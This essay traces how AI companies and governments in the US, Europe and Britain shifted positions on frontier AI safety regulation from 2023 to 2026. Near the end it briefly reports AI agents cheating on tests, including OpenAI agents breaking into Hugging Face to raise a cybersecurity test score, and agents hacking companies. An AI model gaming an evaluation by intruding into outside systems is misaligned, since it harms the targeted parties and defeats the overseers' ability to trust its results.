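OpenAI's change of position on standards is easier to date. At the same hearing, a senator asked Altman whether NIST should set standards for AI, and he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He also suggested that industry could work out the right standards itself, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in July 2024, OpenAI had endorsed a bill that would have had the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, develop voluntary standards. OpenAI's support for even voluntary federal standards therefore weakened at some point between July 2024 and May 2025, a period that includes the election.

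### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's internal safety work declined earlier and for different reasons. In July 2023, the month it made its promises at the White House, the company announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

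*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to that share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Speaking anonymously, they said managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

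Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, both left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members, who had numbered about 25. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago". Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that several more researchers, including the cofounder John Schulman, had left by late August.

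OpenAI continued some safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Later in May, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, which Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead. Work on current models is useful, and the government's testers could share it, but it did not replace what the company had promised in 2023. A committee led by the chief executive is also poorly placed to overrule him.

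Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire him and then stopped coming to work. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Either way, they began before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and about a year before the election. If they did exist from the start, the company hardly retreated from its commitment, because it had done little more than announce it.

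### Anthropic's letters and its call for regulation

Anthropic's position is the best documented because the company put it in writing three times between July and October 2024. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would support it if legislators accepted all its amendments. The company agreed with the bill's aim and wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk.

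Anthropic mainly objected to the state punishing companies before any harm occurred. It proposed that:

- every developer of a model costing more than $100 million should publish a safety plan, whose contents the state would not dictate;
- the state should step in before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger;
- after a catastrophe, courts should consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

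Anthropic concluded from its own experience that a new state agency, with no experience of building AI models, might require the wrong things. The company's leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as models become more dangerous, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. To argue for liability, Anthropic compared AI developers with laptop makers. A court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker could not have prevented them. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

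Wiener's August 15 amendments met several of Anthropic's demands, mainly by removing the new regulatory office and narrowing the fines for violations that had caused no harm. He kept the checks on computing customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's own version, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

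Anthropic stated its terms for supporting the bill in July, got about half of them, and moved about halfway toward support. Anthropic's letters suggest an ordinary negotiation, though AI Now says that the company "waffled". AI Now is right that the support was hedged, since Dario Amodei, who signed the August letter, did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

On October 31, five days before the election, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. It called for public safety plans, incentives to make them effective, and rules simple enough to avoid needless burdens. The company's August letter had listed nearly the same three elements as essential. Anthropic had become more open to strict rules on one point. In July it had told California not to dictate the contents of safety plans, but in October it listed standards set by regulators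 as one possible approach. It still preferred a federal law but wanted states to act if Congress was too slow.

Anthropic cited test results to support its urgency. On a benchmark of real software problems, the best score it cited had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of a science test, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the 81.2% of human experts. Anthropic conceded that someone seeking biological or chemical weapons would gain only a relatively small advantage from current models over existing software and internet tools, but said that the advantage was growing fast. The lack of any catastrophe by late 2024 had not reduced the company's concern. Air Street contrasts Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress about biological risk with the optimistic 15,000-word essay he wrote in 2024, but Anthropic was still warning about that risk in its October statement.

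Anthropic asked for less after the election. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency (Anthropic, 2025). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay calling for binding rules, Amodei recalls that Anthropic settled on transparency as the right approach because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. That simplifies the record, since in 2024 the company had also asked for liability or something similar, writing that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices. Amodei also writes that such modest measures "felt like all that was possible", which is probably the better explanation for Anthropic's position in 2025.

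### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement and Google joined the White House commitments, but neither step obliged the company to support licensing or liability. Google later opposed SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the bill relies on anonymous supporters. By then, Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework, a plan similar to Anthropic's. Google therefore took on new voluntary duties around the same time that it resisted legal ones, and this evidence does not show that it changed its position on either.

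Meta had even less to retreat from, since none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, argued constantly on Twitter in 2023 with people who wanted to pause AI development. By May 2024 Meta was helping to lead the campaign in Washington against strict rules. Astral Codex Ten also reports that Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have been predictable a year earlier. Meta endorsed the bill to codify the AI Safety Institute, but that bill would have imposed no duties on the company.

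Microsoft is more likely to have actually changed its position. In September 2023 its president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which included licensing. In May 2025 he appeared with Altman at the Commerce Committee hearing. According to Lima-Strong's summary, all four executives there urged a hands-off approach. Smith told the senators that the race with China would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

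But Smith does not seem to have renounced licensing at the hearing, and an executive can favor both a license and wide adoption. In 2024, Microsoft is known to have endorsed the institute bill and joined the October letter asking Congress to pass it. Its emphasis changed during the twenty months between the two occasions, but the evidence does not show whether that was before or after the election.

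### Whether SB 1047 changed anyone's mind

AI Now treats the fight over SB 1047 as the moment the industry's promises proved false. It says Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in fifteen months. SB 1047 would have required audits and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so it was not minor. But it was milder than Altman's own proposal because it would not have required companies to have a license.

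Alternatively, companies may not have changed their minds, and SB 1047 may have been the first bill specific enough to show what they had meant. A call for regulation can leave out who would enforce the rules, how quickly a company must report an incident, and how large the fines would be, so each listener can imagine the version they prefer. SB 1047 specified all of these. Anthropic's trouble with its own policy shows that even people who sincerely want a rule may dislike it once they have to apply it.

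If this explanation is right, a company should have objected to particular provisions and become more supportive when legislators changed them, as Anthropic did. Google had never, as far as the record shows, publicly promised to support a rule of this kind, and Meta had resisted strict rules all along, so neither company's opposition is evidence that it changed its position.

OpenAI fits less well. It said it wanted strong action from Washington, and two groups of senators were working on federal licensing in 2024. Romney's group had published its framework in April, and Blumenthal and Hawley were still planning a bill in June. Kwon's letter mentioned neither, though either would have been a good example of the federal approach he said OpenAI preferred. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because neither proposal had become a bill. But together with the voluntary measures OpenAI did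 endorse, it suggests the company had quietly lost interest in licensing by August 2024. The SB 1047 debate exposed this change but probably did not cause it.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies also made stronger safety promises in 2024. On May 21, four days after news broke that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, OpenAI and 15 other companies accepted new voluntary commitments at a summit in South Korea (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

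Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do so, the company promised not to develop or release the model. Under the White House commitments of 2023, companies had promised to test their models, but they had not promised to withhold a model that did badly.

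The Seoul commitments have obvious weaknesses. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and could later change their approach if they explained why. The text provided no penalty for breaking a promise. IBM and Meta signed while leading the campaign against strict rules in Washington. Signing may even have given some companies a reason to oppose regulation, since they could argue that a law was unnecessary. Anthropic, by contrast, described its own policy as a prototype for regulation.

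The commitments led companies to publish safety policies, or at least added to the pressure to do so. In its July letter, Anthropic described its own policy as the industry's first and less than a year old. It also listed frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, so all of these had appeared since September 2023. But in August it complained that some companies still had no such policy and that others were vague about theirs. The UK government added more organizations to the list of signatories on February 7, 2025, more than two weeks after Trump took office.

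A company that was giving up on safety had little reason to make safety promises in May 2024, unless it hoped they would help it avoid binding rules. For most signatories, it is hard to tell that motive from a commitment to safety.

### Military and national security work

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported the change. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the new wording emphasized legality over safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it left room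 for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not build weapons.

OpenAI kept moving toward defense and national security work throughout 2024. On October 17, Fortune (2024) wrote that the company appeared to be "veering into the world of defense and military contracts", and noted that it had just hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir, a data company with many such contracts. A week later, when Biden signed his National Security Memorandum, OpenAI (2024) welcomed it. The company wrote that it had spent several months developing a process for judging possible partnerships, and that the memorandum opened the way to more of them. It already worked with DARPA and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

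The three best-known defense announcements came within a month of the election. Meta opened its Llama models to American military agencies and contractors on November 4, the day before the vote. Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business on November 7, two days after the vote. OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, on December 4.

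Announcement dates do not reliably show when companies made their decisions. Anthropic and its partners announced their agreement two days after the election. They can hardly have negotiated it in that time, so they must have begun before anyone knew who had won. Anthropic had also shown an interest in military and intelligence work in July, when it proposed an amendment to SB 1047 that would have excluded such operations from the bill's definition of critical harm. OpenAI had four weeks between the vote and its announcement, but its January policy change and October statement had already moved it in the same direction.

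Microsoft was already a major defense contractor, so it did not need to change its position. OpenAI still held its new position in July 2026, when its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argued that democracies should be able to use AI to protect people and respond to threats.

None of this is necessarily a retreat from frontier AI safety policy. In his memorandum, Biden asked the military to adopt AI faster but also gave the AI Safety Institute more testing to do, and Anthropic signed its Palantir deal a week after asking for new safety laws. Military work could have weakened support for regulation by giving companies a customer that wanted speed, but no evidence from 2024 shows that it did.

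### Whether the companies were preparing for Trump

If Air Street is right that companies were adjusting to Trump's rising chances, they should have become more nationalistic and less favorable to safety rules in June and July, partly reversed that shift in early August, and resumed it in the fall.

| Date in 2024 | What happened | Kind of change | Trump's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use | National security | Not yet the nominee |
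| May 7 | Altman favors tests for powerful models | Policy | About even |
| Mid-May | OpenAI disbands Superalignment | Internal safety | About even |
| May 21 | 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments | Internal safety | About even |
| July 23 | Anthropic asks for changes to SB 1047 | Policy | Ahead, but falling |
| Late July | OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorse the institute bill | Policy | Ahead, but falling |
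| August 21 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047; Anthropic gives it guarded support | Policy | About even |
| October 24 | OpenAI welcomes Biden's memorandum | National security | Recovering |
| October 31 | Anthropic calls for regulation within 18 months | Policy | Recovering |
| November 4 | Meta opens its models to the military | National security | Vote the next day |
| November 7 | Anthropic announces its Palantir partnership | National security | Elected |
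| December 4 | OpenAI announces its Anduril partnership | National security | Elected |

The companies' policy statements did not follow Trump's odds of winning. OpenAI endorsed a safety bill in late July, when Trump was still the favorite, and opposed another in August, after his lead had shrunk. Anthropic became more favorable to SB 1047 as Trump's chances fell, as would be expected if it were responding to his odds, but legislators had also changed the bill in ways the company had requested. Anthropic then made its most urgent request for regulation in late October, when a company worried about offending Trump would be expected to stay quiet.

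The national security steps fit somewhat better, since most of them came in the fall. But OpenAI made the first one in January, before any state had held a Republican primary. In May, Altman said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies" and that he wanted an American-led coalition to shape where the world's AI data centers went. The letter against SB 1047 cites his July 25 article in *The Washington Post* for the idea of sharing AI with allies. That article appeared while Trump was ahead, but Altman had already raised its theme.

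The Biden administration was also asking AI companies for defense work, so a company that expected Harris to win would have had nearly the same reasons to pursue these contracts. The deals are therefore consistent with several explanations, including commercial pressure and rivalry with China, and offer little support for the election explanation in particular.

Altman suggested another reason public debate had cooled. At the Brookings event, he said people had worried about AI's economic effects a year earlier, then relaxed when GPT-4 had no large detectable impact. He feared they would now take the problem too lightly. His remarks are a contemporary account, from inside the industry, of concern fading because a predicted harm had not arrived, though he was talking about jobs rather than weapons or loss of control.

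The evidence that companies adjusted to Trump is much stronger after the election. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Air Street describes as a longtime Democrat, donated to Trump's inaugural fund. OpenAI published its story about the Red Flag Act a week before the inauguration, and four months later Altman doubted the need for the kind of standards his company had endorsed the previous summer. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The same motives could explain his 2023 testimony, when the senators wanted to hear about licensing.

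## Two comparisons: Europe before the vote and Washington in 2026

The timing of US policy changes alone cannot show how AI policy would have developed if Trump had lost, but comparisons with Europe before the vote and Washington in 2026 can help. If European governments became less willing to regulate AI before November 2024, Trump's victory did not cause that change, and whatever did may have influenced Americans too. If Washington became stricter again in 2026, under Trump and a Republican Congress, then party control alone does not determine how strict policy is.

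### France's change of position in 2023

Kraus argues that Trump's influence alone cannot explain the decline of AI safety, and relies mainly on France's change of position on the AI Act, a binding law for the whole European Union. France proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. About eighteen months later, in November 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models, while negotiators in Brussels were settling the act's final terms.

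The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023), which saw the governments' paper, reported that companies would at first face no sanctions, so the word "mandatory" is misleading. The paper's stated aim was to help European companies compete in "the global race of AI". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote on November 27 that negotiators had been making progress on a graduated approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models, until this "U-turn" put the whole act in doubt. The European Commission then offered a compromise that kept the graduated approach but weakened the rules.

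The paper had become public knowledge by November 19, 2023, almost a year before the US election. Trump did not promise to cancel Biden's executive order until December 2023, so the three governments can hardly have been preparing for an America without AI rules. They were not copying Washington either, since Biden had only just signed the order.

France's change of position is better documented than most of the American ones because France had earlier made a specific proposal for a specific law. But it did so before ChatGPT's release and before Mistral, its best-known AI company, existed, so supporting rules for general-purpose models in 2022 did little harm to French industry.

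The three governments also failed to get pure self-regulation. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to carry out risk assessments and audits before they release advanced models, according to *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. France had changed its mind, but European law still went further on frontier AI than American law.

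### Changes in Europe before and after the American vote

| Subject | Before November 5, 2024 | After November 5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | Sweden's prime minister calls for a pause in carrying out the act |
| EU liability directive | France questions it | The Commission withdraws it |
| Paris summit | France agrees to host it | Leaders emphasize investment and competition |
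| EU competitiveness | An official report blames regulation for holding back technology companies | The Commission announces €50 billion for AI |
| British AI bill | A new government promises legislation | The government keeps putting it off |
| British AI Safety Institute | Studies bias and misinformation as well as severe harm | Changes its name and drops bias |

Kraus writes that France began planning the Paris summit well before Trump's election. The companies' Seoul commitments confirm this, since they named France as the next host in May 2024. But this shows only when France decided to hold a summit. The earlier meetings in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety, and the evidence that Paris would be different comes mostly from the event itself, on February 10 and 11, 2025. According to DFRLab, President Emmanuel Macron said there that Europe would "simplify" its rules and had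 to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and "the rest of the world" plainly included the United States.

The turn to competitiveness has earlier roots. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's economic weakness that criticized the burden of its technology rules. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked for it a year earlier. When she announced the €50 billion in Paris, along with a further €150 billion that companies pledged to invest over five years, she was acting on a diagnosis made before Trump's victory, though his return may have made it more urgent.

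The liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, is a mixed case. It had stalled before the American election, and France already had doubts about it, so the opposition did not depend on Trump. The Commission formally withdrew it only in the first half of 2025, when the new administration was publicly attacking European technology rules.

Britain is much weaker evidence of an early retreat. In its first King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It did not name a bill. Kraus says that Britain "continued delaying" in the first half of 2025, but the speech came less than four months before Trump's victory. A government could easily need that long to draft a bill, so most of the real delay came after the election.

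Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute after the vote. It became the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final statement. The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Trump's officials objected to exactly those subjects, so the timing and content of the change suggest American influence but do not prove it. Britain narrowed what it meant by AI safety but kept frontier safety, as the institute continued its work on severe harm.

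International cooperation on safety was still growing in the months before the vote. In the fall of 2024 the United States announced a network of safety institutes that included France and the EU. The G7's documents that year still discussed AI's risks, though alongside its benefits. Kraus finds one contrary sign at NATO, which began planning in 2024 to adopt new technologies faster. Most of the examples in Kraus's article date from 2025, which fits the article's ranking of the Trump administration first among the causes.

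### Whether each government had its own reasons

France's behavior is relevant to the United States only if the same cause was at work in both countries, and France had strong reasons of its own. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. Kraus describes one of its cofounders, Cédric O, as a former French minister for digital affairs and a founding member of Macron's party. O warned in 2023 that the AI Act could "kill Mistral". Macron had been promoting startups since 2017. Germany also had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' change to pressure from domestic AI companies.

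None of this applied in Washington. American companies led the field, and several were asking Congress for regulation while French companies were asking for less. Steve Scalise's dislike of new agencies can be explained without a company like Mistral. California is a closer parallel, since Governor Newsom, like Macron, wanted to protect a technology industry that he had long encouraged.

Kraus answers the objection by arguing that these domestic pressures had the same origin. ChatGPT's success frightened some people, but it also made companies and governments afraid of missing out. Google's managers declared a "code red", Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and investors funded new companies such as Mistral. A single commercial boom could have produced separate lobbying campaigns in Paris and Sacramento, even if neither government paid attention to the other.

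This is plausible, but the boom did not soften policy everywhere. The Biden administration was as exposed to it as anyone and kept adding safety measures until October 2024, possibly because those measures cost companies little. The AI Act in November 2023 and SB 1047 in August 2024 were both binding, costly and close to becoming law, and the strongest opposition to each came late. That pattern would also explain why the same companies felt able to support voluntary testing in Washington. With only two cases, this explanation is tentative.

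The European dates show that a government could turn against frontier AI rules without Trump's influence, but not why particular Americans turned against them.

### Washington from April to June 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration was still fighting AI safety rules. In April, officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company.

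That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, mainly to help them repair their own systems. When Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. By early May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, which Platformer called a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

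On May 5 CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Companies would give it models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed to let testers see what the models could do.

Federal testing had never stopped, although people often describe the spring of 2026 as its return. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was therefore wrong to call an executive order signed four weeks later the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. Senior officials, who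 had spent the previous year dismissing the subject, became interested in it again in 2026.

Trump nearly signed a stricter order than the one he issued. A draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, according to PPC Land (2026). He was due to sign it on May 21 but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Trump said publicly that he refused because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

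He signed the shorter version on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit. It also praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed.

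Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a publicly available version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, no one had used export controls in this way before. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the order by taking concerns to the White House. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company thought this a poor reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

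On June 26 the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions altogether, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the same week OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news" for customers. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on July 8.

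### Which of the 2026 measures were voluntary

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary |
| June 2 | Executive order on early government access | Voluntary |
| June 12 | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mandatory until June 30 |
| June 26 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request |
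| September 29 | White House accord | Voluntary |

Only the export controls legally compelled a company to do anything, but several analysts think they made the government's other measures less voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and so could not treat a request from the same government as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. Its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary approval system.

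No company has openly refused a request under the June order, so the claim remains untested. It is still persuasive, because the government decided when two leading companies could release their best models. House Republicans had ruled out licensing in June 2024, but two years later a Republican administration was doing something close to it without a new law. The administration completed the rules for early access in August but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet. The licenses that Blumenthal, Hawley and Romney had proposed would at least have had conditions written in a statute.

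### The companies' call for a slower pace

AI companies also changed what they were asking for. Fortune (2026) reports that on July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need more time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

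On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of frontier models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman endorsed the idea by lunchtime and Demis Hassabis by evening, though Hassabis added that the details needed work.

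For Altman this was a large change from his Senate testimony of May 2025, but not a return to his 2023 request for a licensing agency, because agreeing on a pace does not commit a company to any particular law. The call went further than the extinction statement of 2023 because it addressed what the companies themselves should do, but its supporters had not settled what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

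Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The challenge was fair, but a company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a competitor, which is why the signers of the July letter had asked for the government's help.

The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but creates none, and it does not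 slow AI development.

The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023. It improves on them in one respect, because the 2023 commitments did not specify who would audit the companies. But the Biden White House presented its commitments as a bridge to legislation, while Sacks treated the accord as the finished job. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

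### Whether policy followed demonstrated capability

The simplest reading of 2026 is that officials took frontier safety seriously once they had seen something dangerous from an actual model. Platformer attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos. Amodei wrote in June that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and Mythos was his main example, though he is hardly neutral about his own company's model. On this reading, 2026 is the reverse of 2024, when officials may have relaxed because the harms they had heard about had not occurred.

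The timing fits well. Officials were resisting state safety bills in April, discussing federal review by early May and restricting a model by mid-June. The content of the June order fits even better. Mythos had shown that it could hack, and the order defines a covered model entirely by its cyber abilities. Trump's officials responded to the danger they had seen and left out biological weapons and models that evade human control, which Biden's 2023 order had also covered.

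However, officials responded to the same evidence with quite different policies within a few weeks. On May 21, when the administration had known about Mythos for more than a month, Trump refused to sign the 90-day version. On June 2 he accepted 30 days, and on June 12 his Commerce Secretary went much further than either text. New models don't explain every one of these changes. The September accord is even harder to explain, because AI agents had attacked real companies by then and the government responded with a promise of self-policing. If policy closely followed the danger, the accord should have been stricter than the June policies. Capability seems to have put the subject back on the agenda without determining what officials did about it.

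The events of 2026 also don't prove that missing evidence was the main obstacle in 2024. House Republicans objected in 2024 to new agencies, licensing and lawsuits, and the June 2026 order avoids all three, at least on paper. Mythos led the administration to act, but mostly within limits that Republicans had set long before.

### Other causes of the change in 2026

Cyber incidents came too late to have started the change, since the Hugging Face attack happened in July, after the testing agreements, the order and the export controls. They explain the later events much better. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and the sponsors of three state AI laws cited agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies as a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*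 (2026)). Altman's comments about pace also followed the attack.

The security agencies had motives besides fear. By May the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government if it took on more customers. Even an agency that only wanted early use of a powerful hacking tool would have welcomed the June order, which gives the government access to a model before most customers and a say in who gets it next. The AI Safety Institute had led this work under Biden's 2024 memorandum, but the June order gives the NSA the main decision and only consults the institute's parent agency. However, the agencies became interested because of what Mythos could do, so their influence partly reflects the effect of capability on policy.

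A change of staff may have mattered as much. Sacks had left his post as AI czar by early May, and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave by the time of the export controls. Influence passed to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic (Axios' *AI+ Government*). But Lutnick had been hostile to AI regulation in 2025, so his change of position suggests that staff changes don't fully explain the shift, and Sacks still had enough influence on May 21 to help stop the first order. Even so, if the departure of two advisers made stricter policy possible, then policy in 2025 depended on which Republicans were in charge of AI, and not only on the Republican victory.

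Just Security notes speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic's models because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The quarrel could well have made officials harsher, but two weeks later they also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to limit its own release. In July Axios reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable, and that fears about cyberattacks had forced them to improvise in both cases.

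Public opinion explains Washington's actions in the fall of 2026 better than its change of course that spring. By May, anger about data centers was dividing Trump from some of his voters. But most Americans had already favored AI safety standards in 2023, and that did not sway House Republicans in 2024. That long-held preference cannot explain why officials changed course within weeks of Mythos. By September, the midterm elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that companies backed a slower pace partly to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. An administration that wanted to avoid new laws before an election had much the same reason to hold a signing ceremony.
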